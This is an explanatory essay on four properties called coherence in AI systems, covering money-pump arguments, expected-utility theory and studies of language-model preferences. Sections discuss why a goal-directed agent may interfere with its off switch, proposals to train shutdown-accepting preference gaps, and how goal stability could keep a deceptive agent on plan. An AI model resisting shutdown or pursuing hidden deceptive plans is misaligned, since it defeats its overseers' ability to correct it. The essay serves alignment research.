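# Behavioral consistency, preference transitivity and goal stability in AI systems

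## Four properties that are all called coherence

AI researchers use the term "coherence" loosely. It can mean that a system gives consistent answers to the same question, that its choices among different options are consistent with each other, that it pursues the same goal from the start of a task to the end, or that separate copies of it pursue the same goal. The term matters in debates about risk because one long-standing worry is that a very capable system might pursue a single unwanted goal to the exclusion of everything else. Researchers disagree about whether capable systems will be that single-minded.

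Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Utility Engineering* that language models become more coherent as they grow, while Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger and more capable models are often more incoherent. They may both be right, because they measure different properties. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" when they rank every pair of outcomes and never form a cycle. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs rather than from consistent mistakes. As a model grows, its preferences could contain fewer cycles while more of its remaining error comes from variation between runs.

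Single works also use the word in more than one sense. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) bases its claim that coherence improves with scale on studies of models' preferences, wellbeing measures and awareness of their own dispositions. The same passage then discusses training a model to behave alike when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher who later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by coherence, and phrased the question in three ways to make it clearer. He asked whether a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behavior, whether the behavior matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A person who ran many unrelated projects well would rank low on the first phrasing and high on the last. Sohl-Dickstein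 suspected that his respondents had interpreted the question in different ways.

Some of the disagreement does concern a single property. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion about how orderly models' preferences are. Such disputes are easier to recognize once each property has its own name.

### Models, contexts and instances

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. The context is everything the model works from at a given moment, including the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. For each small piece of text it produces, the model computes probabilities for the possible continuations, and the software usually picks among them at random, so the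 same prompt can yield different answers.

An instance is one run of a model in one context. A company can run thousands of instances at once from the same weights, each with its own context. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call such a run a virtual instance, as distinct from a physical instance, which is a particular processor running the model for a time. The distinction matters in practice because a conversation may pass through several data centers, and the same processor may serve many conversations. If a service switches from one model to another mid-conversation, the conversation contains two virtual instances, and the philosopher David Chalmers calls the whole sequence a thread.

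An agent is a system that acts over many steps toward some result, typically a model with access to tools such as a browser or an ordering system. But according to *How to Count AIs*, a legal study of liability for harm by AI agents, what is called a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models.

An agent's objective is the result its actions serve. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Under this description, an observer can infer a system's objective from its behavior without deciding whether it has desires.

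### Definitions and tests

Behavioral consistency means that a system produces the same output or outcome when someone runs the same prompt again or rewords it without changing its meaning. A system can do well with repeated prompts and poorly with reworded ones, and careful studies score the two separately. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), for example, has one score for how similar in meaning the answers are when the exact question is repeated, and another for when the same underlying question is phrased in five ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also separate repeated attempts at one task from rephrasings such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They also distinguish the result from the steps that led to it, since two runs may end in the same purchase after quite different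 searches. An agent may answer "Which supplier is cheapest?" and "Which supplier is best?" differently without being inconsistent, because the two questions differ in meaning.

Transitivity and completeness are properties of a preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, how an agent ranks one against the other. Researchers can read it off from choices or ask for it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds the subject from a single relation, A ≽ B, meaning that A is at least as good as B by the agent's lights. For any pair there are then four possibilities:

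- A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not: the agent prefers A, written A ≻ B.
- B ≽ A holds and A ≽ B does not: the agent prefers B.
- Both hold: the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B.
- Neither holds: the agent has not ranked the pair.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. One can test both by presenting the agent with every pair and looking for cycles and unranked pairs.

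An unranked pair of options is easy to confuse with indifference, but improving one option slightly distinguishes the two. If an agent is indifferent between suppliers A and B, a one-dollar discount from A should make it choose A. If it still prefers neither, it has what decision theorists call a preferential gap. A gap can arise because the agent lacks information or because the options have advantages that cannot be measured on one scale. Some gaps are harmless. An agent that knows A is the best of five suppliers does not need to rank the other four.

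Completeness and transitivity receive so much attention because together they make a utility function possible. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. For a finite list of options, such numbers exist whenever preferences are complete and transitive. A preference cycle rules them out because it would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), and no number is greater than itself. An unranked pair also rules them out, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Only the order of the numbers matters, so for an agent that ranks A over B over C, the values 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 5 and 0.

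Goal stability means keeping the same objective over the steps of a task, under pressure to abandon it, or through retraining. The test compares what the agent works for early with what it works for late. Gradual loss of goal stability is called goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language model agents by Arike and colleagues, defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions.

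The reference to the instructions is important because a clever enough description can make any conduct count as the pursuit of one goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any behavior is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that exact history above all others. A useful test of stability therefore has to state the objective before the run begins. It also has to distinguish the objective from the steps toward it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives the example of a literature review, which can be an instrumental goal in finishing a research project. An agent that moves from the review to the writing still has the same objective, but it would have drifted if it had kept reviewing literature at the expense of the project.

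Cross-instance unity means that separate instances act for the same outcome in the world. Researchers can test for it by giving several instances separate contexts and checking whether they work toward one end state or rival ones. Similar output is poor evidence of unity, because instances competing for the same scarce goods may write nearly identical messages. Instances working toward the same result may also do entirely different jobs, such as negotiating and checking invoices.

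Instances with the same weights can also have different training incentives. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a game in which one model plays a red, a blue and a green player, and training rewards each color's moves only by that color's score, so nothing directly rewards the red moves for helping green. Conversely, two models from different companies could take turns in a task and receive a joint reward. An instance's actual aims may differ from its training incentives, but these examples show why "the same AI" is too vague a phrase to support an argument about cooperation. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit includes the single conversation, the model as a whole and the family of successive models among the things people may mean by one AI.

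### A purchasing agent with one fault at a time

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to choose among suppliers A, B and C. Each of the four versions below has three of the properties and lacks the other.

| Version | What it does | Behavioral consistency | Transitivity and completeness | Goal stability | Cross-instance unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering buyer | Usually ranks A over B over C, but its answer varies with the wording | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
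| Circular buyer | Always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting buyer | Starts by minimizing cost and predictably ends by maximizing speed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divided buyer | Takes its objective from its assigned role, so that its copies work against each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The wavering buyer tries to keep the firm's costs down from the first order to the last, and so does every copy of it. Suppose its choice between any two suppliers depends on the phrasing, and it names the higher-ranked one nine times in ten. The "yes" under transitivity refers to the ranking that emerges over many such questions, which is complete and has no cycle. The answers from a single round of questions can still form a cycle. If the three answers vary independently, the chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 in one direction plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 in the other,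 or 9 percent. For a buyer that tossed a coin each time, the chance would be 25 percent. One observed cycle is therefore weak evidence that an agent's preferences are circular, and only repeating the questions can distinguish circular preferences from inconsistent answers. Random utility models help make this distinction by treating the utility of each option as varying randomly from one choice to the next, often around a typical value.

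The circular buyer has no such randomness. It follows a fixed rule, and a cycle can arise from a rule that sounds sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, due to George Schumm, of someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, where a different ornament decides each comparison. Suppliers can produce the same pattern:

| Supplier | Price per part | Delivery time | Defect rate |
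|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 12 days | 2.0% |
| B | $108 | 10 days | 1.5% |
| C | $104 | 14 days | 1.0% |

Suppose the buyer ignores any difference of less than five dollars, three days or 0.7 percentage points, and chooses on whatever difference is left. Between A and B, only the price difference is large enough to count, so the buyer prefers A. Between B and C, only delivery time counts, so it prefers B. Between C and A, only the defect rate counts, so it prefers C. The buyer gives these answers every time, however the question is phrased, and it ranks every pair, so its preferences are complete and it lacks only transitivity. A trader could exploit it by charging a small fee for each swap around the circle. A buyer could instead lack completeness, the other half of this column. If it could not weigh A's low price against C's low defect rate, and a small discount from A did not settle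 the choice, its preferences would have a gap but no cycle.

The circular buyer gets a "yes" for goal stability because it applies the same purchasing standard from beginning to end, and a "yes" for unity because all its copies apply that standard to stock the same warehouse. Both entries are open to dispute. Someone who identifies an objective with a utility function would say that this buyer has no objective to keep or to share. On that stricter usage, goal stability would require transitivity by definition. The looser usage fits the way people instruct agents, in ordinary words that may not determine a consistent ranking, and it leaves open whether an agent with a lasting goal must also have transitive preferences.

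For the drifting buyer, let A be the cheapest and slowest supplier, C the most expensive and fastest, and B in between on both cost and speed. The buyer's instructions mention only cost, but it chooses by cost for the first hundred orders and by speed for the second hundred. It therefore ranks A over B over C at first, and C over B over A later. Each ranking is complete and has no cycle. The switch between them doesn't violate transitivity, which constrains only the preferences an agent holds at one time. The buyer is behaviorally consistent because it switches after the hundredth order in every rerun. It also has unity if its copies start together, because they switch together and so work for the same outcome at any moment. Copies that started at different times would work for different outcomes during part of the run, and the entry for unity would have to change.

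The divided buyer works for a firm with two plants. One copy is assigned to supply the northern plant and another the southern, and each aims to secure supply for its own plant. Both rank supplier A over B and B over C. When A has stock for only one of them, they bid against each other and the firm pays more. Each copy gives the same answers when questions are reworded and keeps to its role until the end. The difference between the copies doesn't violate behavioral consistency, because a new role changes the meaning of the prompt. Their identical rankings of suppliers don't prevent the conflict. A goal phrased in terms of the agent itself, such as "keep my plant running", can put copies in conflict even when it is worded the same way for all of them.

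So no three of the properties guarantee the fourth, which means that no single property guarantees any other. They may still tend to occur together in actual models, but whether they do has to be measured. Measuring one property cannot substitute for measuring another without evidence that the two are linked.

### Capability and the worth of a goal

None of the four properties measures how well a system performs. For example, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency across repeated attempts at a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point against Hägele and colleagues. It argues that if coherence depends only on the variable share of error, a rock is extremely coherent, and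 so is a broken model that returns the same answer to every input.

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein put intelligence and coherence on separate axes and gave a thermostat as an example of a coherent but unintelligent machine. A commenter objected that simple stimulus-response behavior resembles the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow set of environments. This objection is strong when the systems being compared are very different. A thermostat encounters far fewer situations than a purchasing agent in which it could act at cross-purposes, so an observer may call it coherent even though nobody has tested whether it is.

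Because capability and coherence are separate axes, a less coherent system can also achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability an entity applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total doubled from 100 to 200 while the fraction fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the product would rise from 80 to 120. These figures are only illustrative, and the "fraction applied coherently" combines several properties, but the example shows that a system can become less coherent without becoming less effective.

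A system can have all four properties and still have bad goals. A purchasing agent with all four could send every order to the supplier that pollutes the most, because that supplier is the cheapest and nobody told the agent to consider pollution. Researchers call a system misaligned when what it pursues departs from what its makers or users intend. Sohl-Dickstein distinguished two ways this can happen: the system may pursue the wrong goal, or it may pursue no consistent goal at all. More coherence of any kind helps with the second problem but can worsen the first. Goal stability is the clearest example, because it would keep a deceptive agent on its plan just as it keeps a purchasing agent on its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* describes current agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts as a present safeguard against deception and manipulation.

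## The argument that capable agents must have transitive and complete preferences

The best-known argument that advanced AI will be coherent concerns transitivity and completeness, the two properties that make a utility function possible. An agent without a utility function will, in some situations, give up things it values for nothing. A capable agent could notice such losses and correct the preferences behind them. If it didn't, its developers might, or a competitor that wasted less might displace it. On this view, capable agents end up choosing as though they had utility functions, whatever they wanted at the start.

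Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the motives of advanced AI, illustrated the loss from circular preferences with a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. The traveler therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, worked out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

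### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The circular buyer prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it holds a contract with A and will pay a fee of 1 for any swap to a supplier it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The buyer accepts each time and ends with its original contract, having paid 3. The trader can repeat the sequence until the buyer runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. They call the buyer's strategy dominated, because it could have kept A and paid nothing, which would have been better in one respect it cares about and worse in none.

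A buyer that foresees all three offers can escape this simple version. It knows that if it holds B, it will pay to get A. So once it has paid 1 for C, it compares keeping C with ending up back at A, having paid 3 in total. It prefers C to A, so it stops there, having paid only for a contract it wanted. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his 2022 book on money pumps, therefore designed more elaborate sequences meant to exploit even an agent that knows every offer in advance.

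Agents can also lose by trading at inconsistent rates. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. However much she values oranges relative to apples, she is worse off as long as apples are worth anything to her.

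He applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spent $600,000 to save one life and turned down a chance to save another for $400,000, moving the money would save more lives for the same total. To save the most lives, the administrator must therefore act as though every life had the same price, perhaps $500,000. That price is only approximate when projects are large and indivisible, since the administrator has to pass up even a bargain if it costs more than the whole budget. The administrator need not have a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive. Similarly, an AI system could behave as if it had a utility function without containing one.

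The argument does not determine what an agent should want. Any ranking of the three suppliers would protect the buyer from the trader, even one that put the worst supplier first. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He thinks this matters less than it might seem, because people observing a much more capable system would be unable to spot its remaining failures of coherence. It would therefore make sense for them to treat the system as having a consistent ranking.

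### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In all these examples, the agent knows what each choice will bring. Most real choices are uncertain, and decision theorists describe them as lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about preferences over lotteries. It assumes that the agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, with transitivity holding for "at least as good as" and not only for strict preference. It adds two conditions, for any lotteries X, Y and Z:

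- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z, when both mixtures give Z the same probability (less than 1).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, expected utility is

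EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Yudkowsky considers an offer to trade one apple for a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, more than the apple's 1, so the agent should accept the trade.

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the numbers assigned to them matter as well as their order. For an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, the values 3, 2, 1 and the values 100, 5, 0 describe the same choices when each option leads to a known outcome. Now suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. With the first set of values it is indifferent, since both options have an expected value of 2. With the second it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of 50, compared with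 5 for B.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about how to represent preferences, not about losses or exploitation. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, distinguishes two kinds of result. The first kind shows that an agent with no consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. The second shows that decisions that already have certain consistency properties correspond to some mathematical structure. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind. To show that an agent that never wastes anything maximizes expected utility, one still needs money pumps, or something like them, to establish that an agent will lose by violating any of the four conditions.

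The argument also depends on the claim that losses change agents. Grace describes three ways this could happen. An agent might reform its own preferences after finding that they lead to losses. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, might favor versions that waste less. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. These changes could happen even if nobody involved knew the theorems. For example, a developer that trained a purchasing agent on profit would penalize it for every trip around the circle of suppliers.

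### Whether coherence rules out any behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion is empty because any behavior maximizes some utility function. His construction, which Grace sets out to answer it, assigns utility to whole histories. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the agent's next action, then U(h, a) is 1 if a is what the agent would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps the agent scores 10, and it would score less if it departed from its actual behavior. By this measure, a creature that twitches at random on the ground maximizes expected utility perfectly, and so does the circular buyer, which scores 3 for paying its way around the circle and would have scored less by keeping A.

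If every possible agent maximizes expected utility in this sense, we can't predict how an AI system will behave from the fact that it does so. In particular, that fact gives us no reason to expect the system to gather resources or resist interference. Harmless systems would also maximize expected utility in this sense, so doing so can't be what makes a system dangerous.

One could try to block the construction by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The circular buyer would then count as inconsistent, because it pays to return to the state it started from. But this restriction excludes many ordinary goals, such as keeping a vaccine cold throughout a journey, since finding the vaccine cold at the destination wouldn't show that it had stayed cold. The buyer also never returns to exactly the same state, because time has passed and it remembers the trades.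 Someone has to decide which differences between states count, and the theorem doesn't specify how.

Training may lead capable agents to care about outcomes. A developer who scores an agent on later outcomes, such as cash in the bank at the end of the quarter, will penalize circular trades, and such training is very unlikely to produce an agent that values one exact sequence of swaps. This seems right, and it is a good reason to expect capable systems to care about outcomes. But it depends on what developers reward and how those rewards shape the agent, and Shah's objection shows that a further premise of this kind is necessary.

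Grace replies that the objection concerns logical possibility, while predicting AI depends on probability. Coherence can make some kinds of behavior much more likely without making any behavior impossible. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalize its behavior as coherent. If those preferences and beliefs conflict, the agent has a reason to change even if its conduct would look perfect under some invented utility function.

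She describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the dispute and drive off. Similarly, she imagines a software assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. It is now paying $6 for a membership without the morning classes it paid extra to get. Perhaps it wanted that exact series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to make its weighting consistent.

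Grace guesses that if an agent sometimes acts as if a red ball were worth ten blue ones and sometimes as if it were worth fifteen, reform will probably lead it to settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about the order in which it bought the balls. She expects the reformed agent to be much the same as before but less wasteful, so it will have more effect on the world in the direction it already favored. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles before the next cuts everything outside the core business. She therefore concludes that coherence arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, and at least weakly toward risk.

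Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong this force is, and that humans haven't become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still violate the independence condition in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She also doubts that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own lights, always want to reform. If an agent values an apple at $1 in one comparison and $2 in another, then by its own valuations $1 and $2 are worth the same. It isn't obvious why losing a dollar should count against its preferences when it considered each trade that led to the loss an improvement.

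Her reply therefore restores some content to the argument, but only for systems with something inside them that works like preferences. Researchers would have to measure whether language models have this. The pressure is also more plausible when it comes from developers or competitors, because they have settled preferences of their own, by which the money an agent wastes is a loss to them.

### Whether an agent with gaps loses anything

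Even if incoherent agents face pressure to change, that pressure need not push them toward all four conditions. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) says researchers have claimed that certain theorems show an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He goes through the theorems people cite and argues that none of them shows this.

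| Result | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain conditions have an expected-utility representation | They don't concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
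| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

A short proof shows that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycle of swaps in which it would pay for every swap. Suppose the agent has a price for every possible swap, positive if it would pay and negative if someone would have to pay it. Suppose also that no series of swaps that ends where it began leaves the agent with less money. Then the prices around any loop can't add up to more than zero, so the agent can't be willing to pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A.

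However, the proof assumes completeness, the point most in dispute, because an agent with a price for every swap has already compared every pair of options. The absence of cycles is also a weaker condition than transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but hasn't ranked A against C, its preferences contain no cycle but aren't transitive. Thornley says Omohundro confuses the two conditions in his 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, which Thornley takes to be the original source of the claim about exploitation. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If completeness fails, those arguments lose a premise too.

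In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump argument for completeness. Let A be a Fabergé egg, A+ the same egg plus a dollar, and B a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. It starts with A+. Since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may trade A+ for B. Since it doesn't prefer B to A, it may then trade B for A. If it makes both trades, it ends up a dollar worse off than if it had kept A+.

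But the agent's preferences didn't require it to accept either offer. Unlike the circular buyer, which preferred each new contract to the one it held, this agent merely had no objection to each swap. Thornley concludes that it can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for the album, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences.

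He also argues that the policy will never require the agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can work backward from its later choices to its earlier ones. Suppose the agent turns down X for a choice between Y and Z. An agent that plans ahead would do this only if at least one of Y and Z were no worse than X. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X, leaving the agent to take Z even though Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both later options would then be worse than X, so the agent wouldn't have turned X down.

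An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming might end up with only bad options, but Thornley would blame that loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

The policy has drawbacks. The agent must remember what it has refused, so an agent that loses its records between trades could still lose the dollar. Its choices also depend on its past. It would refuse to swap the album for the egg if it had once held the egg and the dollar, but might accept if it had owned the album all along. Some philosophers consider this irrational because they think only the options still available should matter to a choice. For a prediction about AI, though, it is enough that an agent could work this way without wasting anything, and Thornley argues convincingly that one could.

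Money pumps give little reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences, but agents could acquire such preferences in other ways. For example, developers who train a system on a single numerical score assign a value to every outcome they score, which may leave few gaps in the system's preferences.

### Gaps as a way to make agents accept shutdown

Thornley has also proposed using preferential gaps to make agents less likely to resist being switched off. An agent with almost any lasting goal will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches it off, which gives it a reason to interfere with its off switch. He suggests training agents to have preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time.

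A purchasing agent of this kind would rather complete twelve orders than ten if it is going to stop on Monday, and sixty rather than fifty if it is going to stop on Friday. But it does not rank stopping on Monday with twelve orders against stopping on Friday with sixty.

Indifference would not be enough. An agent indifferent between a Monday stop and a Friday stop would favor Friday as soon as someone added a single order to Friday's total, and would then have a reason to block the switch. An agent with a gap between the two options would still prefer neither after such a small improvement. Blocking the switch would also take effort away from orders, so this agent would complete fewer whether it stopped on Monday or Friday. It therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

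One objection comes from the policy that protects agents with preference gaps from exploitation, which is never to accept an outcome worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose an agent could stop on Monday with twelve orders but chooses to run until Friday instead. An operator then reaches for a switch that would stop it on Monday with ten. That outcome is worse than the one the agent turned down, so under the policy it has a reason to block the switch if it can. The policy can therefore favor resistance even though the gap itself doesn't. A designer could exempt shutdown from the policy, but the agent would then sometimes lose two orders for nothing.

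Another objection is that a sophisticated agent would close its own gaps. Suppose a gap is a disagreement between two standards inside the agent, and the agent refuses any trade that is worse by either one. It is equally likely to be offered either of two trades. The first is worth +3 by one standard and −1 by the other, and the second is worth −1 and +3. The agent would refuse both. But if it committed in advance to accept whichever trade it was offered, the expected value would be 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1 by both standards. An agent that could bind itself would have good reason to do so, and afterward it would act as though it ranked the options in each trade. If it could make a similar commitment about when to stop, it might end up with a preference about shutdown. The objection is weaker if the agent simply has no standard for comparing stopping on Monday with stopping on Friday, because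 then it has no competing standards to reconcile.

The proposal also depends on whether training can produce a real gap. Developers could test for one by adding an order to the Friday outcome and checking whether the agent still sometimes chooses Monday. Passing that test in familiar situations wouldn't guarantee the same behavior when the stakes were higher. An agent without a preference about when it stops also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might disable the switch by accident and not repair it.

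### How far exploitability reaches

All of these arguments concern the preferences an agent holds at one time. The drifting buyer, which changes from minimizing cost to maximizing speed, has complete and transitive preferences before and after the change. Each copy of the divided buyer serves its own plant and also has complete and transitive preferences. A trader may still be able to make money from either buyer.

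Suppose a warehouse has one delivery setting, either X (cheap) or Y (fast), and changing it costs 1. An agent prefers X every morning and Y every evening, and pays for each change. After 60 days it has paid 120 and the setting is back where it started. Two copies of one model, one that always prefers X and one that always prefers Y, would spend the same 120 if they took turns changing the setting. An observer who saw only the payments couldn't tell these two cases apart, or distinguish either from a cycle in a single agent's preferences.

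Whether the changeable agent has lost anything depends on what it wants the setting for. If cheap delivery is better by day and fast delivery is better by night, the agent has paid a fair price for what it wanted. Grace makes a similar point about a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveler, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

If only the setting at the end of the 60 days matters, nearly all the payments were wasted. Leaving the setting at either X or Y would have been cheaper than switching back and forth. But X ranks higher in the morning and Y ranks higher in the evening, so saying that the agent should have stuck with X gives the morning ranking priority over the evening one.

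In some cases the agent could have done better by both rankings. Suppose each ranking depends only on the total time spent at its favored setting. Daily switching gives X and Y half the time each. Choosing X for the first 30 days and Y for the next 30 does the same with only two changes of setting instead of 120. An agent that can predict its own changes of mind therefore has a reason to strike a bargain between its present and future preferences, or to prevent the changes of mind, as agents that protect their goals would. The bargain avoids the waste but leaves the preferences just as changeable. The loss is therefore a reason to plan across time, and goal stability is only one way to do that.

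With two copies it is even less clear who loses. If each has its own budget and cares only about its own plant, they are like rival firms that keep outbidding each other. Both might be better off with a truce, but neither has acted against its own ranking or has an internal conflict to resolve. The company that funds both copies does lose, since it pays 120 for a setting that keeps changing. Grace describes a comparable loss between an owner and an AI. The owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent, but the two together could have done better.

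So exploitability can put pressure on agents that change their minds or copies that disagree, but only if someone bears the costs on both sides and can do something about them. This may be the agent itself, if it cares about its future spending. With separate copies, it is more likely to be the owner, or a competitor whose copies waste less. The owner has a reason to stop the payments, and doesn't need to give the copies a common goal to do it. It would be enough to let only one copy change the setting, and the other could still prefer Y.

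## Whether language models choose by a single ranking, and whether the ranking guides what they do

According to the exploitation argument, capable agents will come to have transitive and complete preferences. Researchers can test this on language models by giving a model the same choice thousands of times and checking whether its answers fit one ranking. They can also test the argument's assumption that an agent with a ranking acts on it.

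### Forced choices over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues made the main case that large models have a single ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-weight (anyone can download the weights) and five proprietary. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had rarely come up.

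They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. This is a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and spread σ(x). The utilities of different outcomes vary independently, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half and large positive numbers becoming probabilities close to 1. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher average 92 percent of the time. If both spreads are 2, that falls to 64 percent. The averages supply one ranking, and the formula treats every departure from it as noise. The evidence for a single ranking is stronger when the formula better predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit. Its predictions improved steadily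 as models grew.

Cycles also became rarer as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent for random choices. An agent with a fixed ranking that named the higher-ranked option 99 times in 100 would produce cycles about 1 percent of the time, so the result is consistent with a ranking applied with few errors. However, the outcomes were so varied that many comparisons must have been easy. A model could rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike, without having much of a value system.

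Other results also support a ranking. Larger models valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabeled the options. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that something like the ranking exists inside the model, although such a formula can also detect information that the model never uses.

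Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found similar consistency in financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and risk. The choices were transitive or nearly so, and the models rejected portfolios that were worse in both respects. But how strongly a model favored a portfolio could change if that portfolio was moved to a different place on the menu, or if a third was added that was plainly worse than one already there. These changes altered the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

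Buchanan and Foster also prove that a language model's method of picking its next word is a random utility model. The model gives each possible word a score, and the software in effect adds random noise and picks the word with the highest total. This holds for any single prompt, whatever the model prefers, because of how the software turns scores into probabilities. A meaningful test therefore requires changing the menu to see whether options keep their relative scores, and the results with the third portfolio show that they don't quite.

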